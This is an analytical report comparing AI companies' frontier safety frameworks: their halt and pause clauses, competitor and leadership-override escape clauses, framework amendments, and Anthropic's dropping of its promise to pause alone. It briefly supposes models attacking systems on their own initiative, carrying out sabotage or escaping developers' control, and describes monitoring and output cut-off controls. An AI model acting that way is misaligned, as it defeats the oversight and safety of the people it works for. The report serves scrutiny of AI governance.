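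Microsoft would have to stop both training and deployment if it couldn't sufficiently mitigate any risk, whether or not the model had crossed a particular threshold. Amazon could finish training, because its promise covers only deployment. It tests a model again after applying safeguards and will not deploy it if they fall short, for example because people can still reliably get the model to behave dangerously.

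G42 must restrict deployment if its safeguards against misuse are weak, and pause further development if the model's weights are poorly protected against theft. In this example only the misuse safeguards have failed, so training could go on. The division makes sense, because every improvement to a poorly guarded model adds to what a thief could steal. But restricting deployment is weaker than withholding the model, so G42 might still supply it to selected customers.

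Under OpenAI's framework, this model would be High, so the company could finish training it under suitable security but could not release it. If testers rated it Critical, OpenAI would have to halt development.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that "uniquely" enables an attack if it can't mitigate the risk. Whether a model does so depends partly on what other tools can do. If the model only gives significant help, Meta can keep developing it but can't release it.

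Google DeepMind's framework mostly describes when the company may proceed. The company will release a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal body has accepted its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 also lists circumstances in which the company will deem the risk of further development acceptable, such as adequate protection of the weights. The list begins with "if, for example", so other circumstances might also qualify. METR counts this passage as a condition for halting development, though it only implies one.

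This model would not breach any of xAI's numerical limits, because they cover only biology, chemistry and honesty. xAI's condition for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. METR treats these limits as conditions for halting deployment. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. A "risk acceptance criterion" implies that xAI will hold back a model that fails to meet it, but the company does not say so explicitly.

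The remaining companies promise very little in this case. Naver writes that it "should" deploy only systems whose safeguards have proven effective, and adds that "in theory" there may be systems it should not deploy. Nvidia would have to decide whether a pause is "necessary". Magic says that its measures for a model that passes a red line "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case". Cohere's framework has no clause that covers this case.

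Magic has one trigger that is unusually easy to check. If a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, at the end of a training run, Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability tests before it develops models much further. If the tests aren't ready, it "will halt" until they are. Programming skill is only loosely related to danger, and the halt ends once the tests exist, whatever they later find. But anyone who can run the benchmark can tell whether Magic must halt, and the rule keeps the company from training past the point where it can measure the risk.

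### Staff access and models already in service

Most of these clauses allow a company to use a dangerous model internally. G42 describes its mitigation levels as protection for products deployed externally. Amazon promises not to "deploy" such a model, but doesn't say in the passages METR quotes whether use by its own engineers counts. Meta's rule at the High level covers only release, and even at the Critical level a small number of experts keep access.

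OpenAI and Google DeepMind go further. OpenAI applies its framework to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that it deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. Google DeepMind requires an adequate safety case before large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach a threshold in AI research. It could let thousands of staff use a model that had reached only its cyber threshold without such a case. This exemption is understandable if the main worry is that customers will carry out cyberattacks, but it doesn't address the danger that the model attacks something on its own initiative.

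Even fewer companies promise to withdraw a released model. Stelling and colleagues criticised OpenAI for leaving withdrawal out of its clause. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks of leaving it running are material and unjustifiable, which allows a shutdown but does not require one. Microsoft promises to pause "deployment", which could cover services already running or only new launches.

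Several companies keep testing their models after launch. Microsoft checks its most advanced models at least every six months, and Amazon re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update. Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities. These checks can reveal that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, for instance because outsiders have found better ways to use it. A company that hadn't promised to withdraw such a model would then have to decide how to respond while customers depended on it.

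### What has to happen before work resumes

The strength of a commitment to halt depends on the condition for ending the halt. OpenAI's clause on Critical models calls for a halt until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, this means that OpenAI may resume once it has described adequate safeguards, even if it has not built them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks of a Critical model during development. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI must first specify the safeguards and then put them in place, but only the first step is stated as a condition for ending the halt.

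Microsoft will resume at "the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". This standard is demanding in one respect, since a company can't meet it just by drawing up a plan. But it leaves open who judges whether the practices have evolved far enough, and whether Microsoft must show that they work on the model in question.

Meta's 2025 framework has the most detailed procedure. When a model appears to enable a threat scenario uniquely, Meta pauses development and reduces the risk as far as it can. It then investigates whether other barriers remain between the scenario and a catastrophe. If there are any, Meta adds new scenarios to its framework, repeats its assessment and assigns the model to the risk level that now fits. If there are none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has found adequate ones.

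If a model enabled a small group to carry out the complex laboratory work for a biological weapon, Meta might find that the group still couldn't produce the agent in quantity. It would then write a scenario that includes large-scale production, and the model might no longer count as Critical. This may well be the right conclusion, because completing one step does not cause a catastrophe. But Meta would be redrawing its threshold while that threshold was holding up a model, when a company has the most reason to find another barrier. An outside check on the new scenario would make the procedure much more convincing.

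Even a company that has stopped may decide for itself when it is confident enough to restart. When OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

### Why the best mark is 50 per cent

Stelling and colleagues marked the halt clauses under a separate criterion. To earn full marks, a company must commit to pausing development, deployment or both whenever it can't show that its safeguards meet the required threshold. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a released model. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, and the other eight companies scored 25 per cent or less.

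All four companies fell short. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical threshold but left out withdrawal. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used softer language about deployment. xAI lost marks for hedging. Meta clearly committed to stopping, but its "uniquely enable" test compares a model with what already exists instead of measuring the absolute harm it could do.

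The study's appendix lists different marks for two companies, 75 per cent for Meta and 25 for OpenAI. The marks of 50 seem to be the final ones, because with the researchers' own weights they produce the totals in the main results for risk analysis (the area that covers thresholds, safeguard targets and halt clauses): 27 per cent for Meta and 28 for OpenAI. The appendix marks produce 30 and 25. For the other eight companies, the marks in the appendix are 25 per cent for Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia, 10 for Google DeepMind and Naver, and zero for Cohere.

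Microsoft's score looks harsh. The company promises without qualification to pause both development and deployment, yet it scored the same as Nvidia, which refers to "mechanisms", and half as much as xAI, which says only that it "may" shut a system down. One likely reason is that the criterion covers breadth as well as firmness. xAI addresses a system that is already running, while Microsoft's commitment is a single sentence without thresholds or a procedure. Microsoft would rank well above xAI on firmness alone.

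The mark for the halt clause also counts for only 3.25 per cent of a company's overall score in the study. A company could delete its halt clause and lose at most about three points out of 100, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a company would stop.

### Did the companies weaken their promises?

According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached". Some cited conditions that depend on competitors. Reviewers on the panel that graded the companies for the institute described a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

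Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and her co-authors were studying them. The researchers compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and xAI's February 2025 draft with its final August text. Most of the changes they list are to the provisions around the halt clause, which cover what triggers it, who applies it, and what the company does after release.

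| Company | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Trigger for AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case after release | "will be updated" through attacks by testers and revised threat models | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Who decides | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
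| xAI | General verb for commitments | "would" | "may" |
| xAI | Outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to external testing | "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted publications |
| xAI | Warning law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "may notify" |

**Google DeepMind's** frameworks best support the institute's claim. Under the first, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before its mitigations were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development or add extra protocols. The passages METR quotes from version 3.0 contain no similar provision, only the list of circumstances in which the company may continue.

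Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave an example of a model that would cross the line: one that doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Under version 3.0, an evaluator could choose a later and faster period as the "historical" rate and conclude that the same model had not crossed it. Version 3.0 also replaces the three councils with an unnamed function, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for that choice. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still could not tell which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and it urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

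But the institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. A company that must justify large-scale use of a model by its own staff has more occasions to stop than one that considers only public release. Google DeepMind has weakened its promise to hold a model back, but calling that promise void goes too far.

**OpenAI** has kept an explicit commitment to stop. Its first framework, a test version from December 2023, graded each model by the risk that remained after mitigation. OpenAI could release a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI instead grades capabilities and judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

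Under both versions, OpenAI can't release a model with inadequate safeguards, and development stops if a model is rated Critical. The 2023 version set a fixed bar for release, which a model failed if OpenAI's own scorecard rated its remaining risk as high. Version 2 doesn't grade the risk that remains after mitigation and only requires a judgement that it is sufficiently small, so a breach is harder to prove. Version 2 also has a clause on competitors' conduct that loosens the commitment further. Together these changes weaken the framework, though less directly than Google DeepMind's changes weakened its own.

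The claim that **Meta** weakened its promise to stop is the hardest to confirm. Its 2025 clause was among the firmest in the industry, with "stop development" at one level and "do not release" at another. Meta revised the framework in April 2026, and the institute names Meta among the four companies in its key findings. Yet its main recommendations to Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, whereas it tells both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their commitments to pause. The institute also praises the revision for covering loss of control, which was not a risk area in the 2025 text. The April 2026 framework may have a wider scope and a weaker promise to stop, but the institute's summary contains no change of wording that would prove the promise is weaker.

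**xAI** is not on the institute's list, although its change from "would" to "may" is as clear a weakening as any on the list. The passages it changed include its shutdown clause.

Stelling and her colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they documented at Google DeepMind and xAI. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or might drop a commitment after learning that it was badly designed. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from a retreat unless the company publishes its reasons, as all the signatories promised in Seoul to do. Anthropic did explain at length why it gave up its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

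Some companies now put more emphasis on stopping together. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Like many of the individual halt clauses, the proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

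### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI's halt clause is likely to change again because the company decided in August 2026 to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring increases the computing power required by about 20 per cent.

OpenAI set out the direction of the rewrite on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The document argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, a standard OpenAI calls an aspiration. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

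The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November hold a model at each stage until somebody determines that it is safe enough, whereas version 2 lets work continue until somebody determines that the model has reached a threshold. With the reviews, a delay or disagreement therefore holds the model back. The change also addresses a criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely.

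In other respects, the reviews in the November text commit OpenAI to less than those in version 2. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing the evidence and recommending what to do, while under the November text the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI also hasn't publicly specified a review result that would oblige it to stop.

OpenAI has made stopping quicker in practice. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on a "control room" that can cut off further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Somebody at OpenAI still has to give that order, but the company built the control into the systems that run its models, so it doesn't rely on each research project to shut itself down. Stelling and colleagues had asked companies to explain how they would carry out a pause, and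 a mechanism like this is part of the answer.

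## Which wording lets a company go ahead anyway?

Most frameworks have halt clauses but also let a company proceed, or lower its safeguards, after a model reaches a threshold. The table sorts these escape clauses by how they work. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have since revised the texts quoted here.

| Type of clause | Framework | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verb | OpenAI, Version 2 | "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Outside review is optional |
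| Competitor clause | OpenAI, Version 2 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Safeguards can weaken after a rival builds a dangerous model |
| Competitor clause | Anthropic, version 2.2 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Safeguards can weaken if Anthropic adds little to the risk from rivals |
| Relative threshold | Meta, 2025 | "uniquely enable" | A model isn't Critical if something else offers the same help |
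| Leadership override | OpenAI, Version 2 | "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" | The chief executive can bypass the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |
| Weighing of benefits | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "safety with innovation" | Expected benefits can count in favour of release |
| Right to amend | OpenAI, Version 2 | "living document" | The company can change the threshold or the promise |

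### "May", "as appropriate" and "when feasible"

A company that says it "may notify" the police can choose not to without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks hedge their commitments to pause with similar phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". When xAI changed "would" to "may" in August 2025, its scores in their study fell for outside verification, external audits, escalation and information sharing.

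Companies also hedge their promises about outside testing. In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties to test a model's capabilities only if it decides that the launch warrants deeper tests, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI judges both conditions itself, so if it launches a model without an outside test, the public can't tell whether it broke the promise or decided the conditions weren't met.

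Firm wording can leave a company just as much room if the standard is vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and covers less severe harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It states that a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, but OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

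The forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar objection to Version 2. OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so in the reviewer's opinion the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Some companies promise to work out their safeguards later. Google DeepMind refers to "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", and Anthropic's version 2.2 promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme without setting out the audit. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. This flexibility is practical because nobody knows which defences will work against models that don't exist yet. But it also lets a company wait until a model reaches the threshold and then declare that its existing safeguards are the ones it needs.

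### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model raises the risk of severe harm in the world and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did. It must also meet three conditions:

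- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, refers only to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. Under the framework itself, a model that a rival has built but not released could also trigger the clause, though OpenAI would find it hard to confirm anything rigorously about a model it can't use.

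The last condition is easy to meet if a rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival's filter blocked 60 per cent of harmful requests, a filter that blocked 70 per cent would satisfy the condition, even if OpenAI normally required 99.9 per cent. Whether OpenAI could make that change would then depend on what it counts as a meaningful increase in risk, which the framework doesn't quantify. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model.

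OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges, in its ordinary review, whether safeguards are sufficient for a launch. The passage describing this review doesn't mention the three conditions. The group could conclude that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, and recommend release on that basis. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it would then have to announce that it had adjusted its safeguards.

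Anthropic used similar reasoning for its clause in version 2.2. If a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic might be small enough to justify lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to take regulatory action. OpenAI's clause doesn't include a promise to seek regulation.

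Google DeepMind made its safeguards more broadly conditional. In February 2025, it described some of them as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 also lets the company justify a deployment by how little it adds to the risk from competitors. They found no such provision for individual deployment decisions in version 2.0, but the February 2025 disclaimer could apply to whole protocols.

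Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. The Future of Life Institute complains that the industry is in a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because another has. OpenAI cites the same danger in its framework as the reason for keeping its safeguards above the rival's.

### How small risks add up

Competitor clauses can raise the total risk even if every company applies its own clause honestly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an attack with more than a thousand deaths is 1 per cent a year before any of five companies releases its newest model. Each company would refuse to release a model that raised this chance to 1.5 per cent by itself. But each also has a competitor clause, and considers an increase of up to one-tenth of the existing risk too small to matter. The companies release their models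 one after another, and each model raises the existing risk by one-tenth.

| Company | Yearly risk before release | Added by its model | Yearly risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 0.10 points | 1.10% |
| B | 1.10% | 0.11 points | 1.21% |
| C | 1.21% | 0.12 points | 1.33% |
| D | 1.33% | 0.13 points | 1.46% |
| E | 1.46% | 0.15 points | 1.61% |

All five companies pass their own tests, but together they have raised the risk to 1.61 per cent, which none of them would have accepted from a single model. Company E also adds about 50 per cent more risk than Company A, because it compares its model with a risk that the other four have already raised. If the companies had agreed to keep the total below 1.5 per cent, E could have added only 0.04 percentage points.

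OpenAI's condition about overall risk doesn't rule out this outcome, because it concerns the effect of OpenAI's own adjustment. A company in E's position could truthfully say that its adjustment added only 0.15 points. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against it.

Risks add up like this only if each new model gives attackers something extra. If A's model already guides them through every step of an attack, B's may add almost nothing, and B could reasonably count only the difference. But even near-identical models give attackers more chances to get past safeguards. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each company's safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently, access to five companies' models gives the attacker a 41 per cent chance of getting past at least one company's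 safeguards.

### Thresholds that move with the market

A competitor clause lets a company lower the safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, competitors' models could affect whether a model crossed the threshold at all, because a model was Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

Suppose a rival releases a model in March that can guide a small group through a particular attack, and Meta finishes a model with the same ability in June. Meta wouldn't have to stop developing its model, because the model wouldn't uniquely enable the attack. It would still have to withhold the model from release, because the model would count as High. If Meta had finished first, it would also have had to stop development, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

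OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools is fixed, so a rival's release can't keep an OpenAI model from reaching High. It can only affect the safeguards OpenAI requires once a model has reached High, and under the competitor clause OpenAI has to announce any reduction. Under Meta's test, the company has nothing to announce if a model never reaches the threshold. To check whether Meta had applied its rule correctly, an outsider would have to know what every comparable tool could do on the day of the assessment.

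### Who can overrule the safety advisers?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and is responsible for resourcing its work. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", meaning that leaders may decide without it.

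OpenAI could let its leaders halt a model on their own authority and still require the advisers' agreement before a release. If a model turned out to be dangerous overnight, leaders should be able to stop it before the advisers had met, but that urgency doesn't justify letting them release a model without the advisers' agreement.

Other companies give this power to different people. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Anthropic also sent reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

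OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver 90 per cent for board oversight of risk, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. On paper, OpenAI has one of the strongest checks on its leaders in the industry.

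Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judged the same document much more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, a method from the study of design that examines what an object makes possible for a particular user. The method sorts these effects under six verbs: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate refuses entry. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

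The researchers first compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories. They then chose verbs to describe what each passage on decision-making meant for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. For instance, the passage that lets leaders "approve or reject" the advisers' recommendations *allows* the chief executive to reject them. The passage on the board's power to reverse a decision only *requests* that the board step in when necessary.

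They report three main findings:

- **Few risks receive attention.** The framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research in another three. In the remaining 18 it merely allows evaluation, and it demands evaluation in none.
- **Models below High face no extra safeguards.** Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework *encourages* OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" ability to enable severe harm, because Version 2 dropped that level. They point out that OpenAI had earlier released its o1 model with a Medium rating for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.
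- **The chief executive can go further.** The framework allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

They rarely used the strongest verbs. They found no demands, and the only passage they labeled "refuse" prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking the leadership's decisions. The only firm limit they identified in the framework therefore restricts the safety advisers, not the company's leaders.

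The method shows clearly who can overrule whom, but it doesn't separate firm promises from loose ones very well. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary framework, even one that plainly required the company to stop and gave outsiders a veto. "Encourages" is also too strong a word for the Medium level, and "allows" would describe the change better. OpenAI said it removed the label because the label played no operational part in its work, and the 2023 framework already permitted the release of Medium models.

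The researchers also discount the board's oversight because, they write, the chief executive co-leads the Safety and Security Committee. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which can't establish who led it when Version 2 appeared a year later.

Somebody has to decide when safeguards are sufficient, so the chief executive's power could be read more favourably as a power to apply the rule, not to waive it. That is hard to reconcile with the power to accept "any" residual risk, since the framework sets no upper limit. Adding a sentence to confirm that the power applies only once the safeguards meet the required standard would remove the doubt.

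### Weighing benefits against risk

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind says it assesses risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation. Stelling and colleagues criticised the framework for not explaining how the company does this. Every company that releases a useful product weighs benefits against risks in some way, and withholding a model can also do harm, for instance by delaying medical research.

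A threshold no longer works as a limit if benefits can offset the risk above it. Suppose a company sets its limit at a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a new model carries a chance of one in 1,000. Under a fixed limit, the company has to wait for better safeguards. If it may weigh benefits, it can argue that the model will save enough lives to justify the higher risk. If it doubled its estimate of the lives saved, it could justify twice the risk. The company estimates both the risk and the benefits, and it earns the revenue from a release, while much of the risk falls on people who are not its customers.

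Companies can weigh costs in the same way. Meta promised in 2025 to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The first limit is unavoidable, but the second lets Meta omit a security measure because it costs too much, and Meta didn't say what cost would be too high.

### Changing the framework itself

The broadest way around a framework's limits is to change the framework. Under Version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, but the leadership decides, as it does for launches. The chief executive can therefore approve a release and also change the rule that governs it, though the board can reverse the decision.

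An amendment can remove a whole subject from the framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion, so even an extremely persuasive model can't trigger the halt clause on that ground. Fortune described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. OpenAI replied in the framework that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for misuse after release.

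OpenAI published a log of twelve changes with Version 2, a kind of record that Stelling and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind and xAI for leaving out. But the log introduces the competitor clause with the words "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had dropped a workstream dedicated to finding new categories of risk, a change the log omits.

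The timing of an amendment also matters. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. When it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier. Constantin reported that its reason was that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

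That explanation is plausible, and a rewrite can also make rules stricter. At the same time, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. But a company has the strongest incentive to loosen its framework when a model is at the threshold, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that unexplained changes may matter more near an important release. A company could reduce this problem by applying stricter rules immediately and looser rules only to models it starts training after publishing them.

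### Why companies want room to manoeuvre

Companies defend discretion by arguing that nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. For example, a new kind of safeguard may work better than the one in the framework. Discretion can also make a company more cautious, as OpenAI was when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn, but it doesn't suit one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They concluded that the current frameworks are closer to the kind meant for learning.

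Competitor clauses have a separate defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careful company's similar model would add 0.01 percentage points. If the careful company withholds its model, it prevents very little harm. Stopping could even increase the total risk, because its customers may move to the careless company, which would have more money to build its next model.

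This argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker who can't use one model can turn to another. It is much weaker for loss of control. If one company's model escapes its developers' control, releasing a second company's model still adds a separate danger.

The defence also assumes that the rival will continue whether or not the company stops. Two careful companies with competitor clauses could both hold back while waiting to see what the other does, but once a less careful developer goes ahead, both can invoke their clauses. The least careful company can then determine how fast they all proceed, unless the companies or their governments agree on a common limit.

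### Does the Seoul pledge permit these clauses?

The Seoul commitments make no exception for cases where a competitor has released a dangerous model. Under Paragraph IV, a company compares its own model's residual risk with its own threshold, and a rival's release does not make that model less dangerous.

Companies have wide freedom to choose the threshold. Paragraph II lets them consider the setting in which people will use a model, which could include the other models available. Meta's "uniquely enable" test may therefore comply with the letter of the commitments, as long as somebody can assess whether a model meets it. OpenAI could likewise argue that its limit has always concerned the risk the company adds to the world. It would then need to specify how much added risk is intolerable, because the signatories promised thresholds that people can check.

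A clause that lowers the safeguards but leaves the threshold in place is harder to reconcile with the pledge. If the weaker safeguards no longer keep residual risk below the threshold, the company has to stop or raise the threshold. The preamble allows it to revise its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. Public acknowledgement, which OpenAI requires of itself, partly meets that duty. Benefits can't justify a risk above the threshold, since paragraph IV concerns only risk. A chief executive may decide for the company whether the risk is below the threshold, but knowingly accepting a risk above it breaks the pledge.

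Tyler Johnston, who published a report card on the frameworks when they fell due in February 2025, asked whether documents with such disclaimers fulfilled the commitments at all. He singled out Google DeepMind's statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other organisations, and Meta's phrase "commercially practicable". He saw some value in companies publishing their intentions, partly because lawmakers might build on them, but wanted companies to label non-binding plans as non-binding.

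Google DeepMind and Meta published the frameworks they had promised. But Google DeepMind reserved the right not to follow its own protocols if others didn't adopt similar ones, although in Seoul it had promised to stop regardless of what other developers did.

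## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone?

For more than two years, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its reasons matter beyond the company because many others had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's.

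### A promise with a footnote

The original policy of September 2023 relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund (2026) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the promise through the later versions. At first, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help prevent it.

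Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but widened the exception. The company could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund report that many people took the promise to be binding.

Anthropic also loosened some of the rules for when it would have to pause. In version 2.0 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) admits in its update log that it had not fully met the earlier rules. One round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

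In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet, and a pause therefore less likely.

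Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and gave its halt clause 50 per cent. The text that replaced version 2.2 would probably score lower on that criterion because most of the commitment to pause has gone.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises both as of version 3.0.

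| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it thinks every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel weapons deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
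| Opportunities for serious sabotage by the AI itself | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | The models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and seek outside review | Neither state-backed users, company insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

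Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, to meet the industry standard on its own for known weapons and sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research, where the danger is greatest. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

Two kinds of public document are meant to make up for the lost commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. These goals are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress against them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. They cover all publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose significant extra risks.

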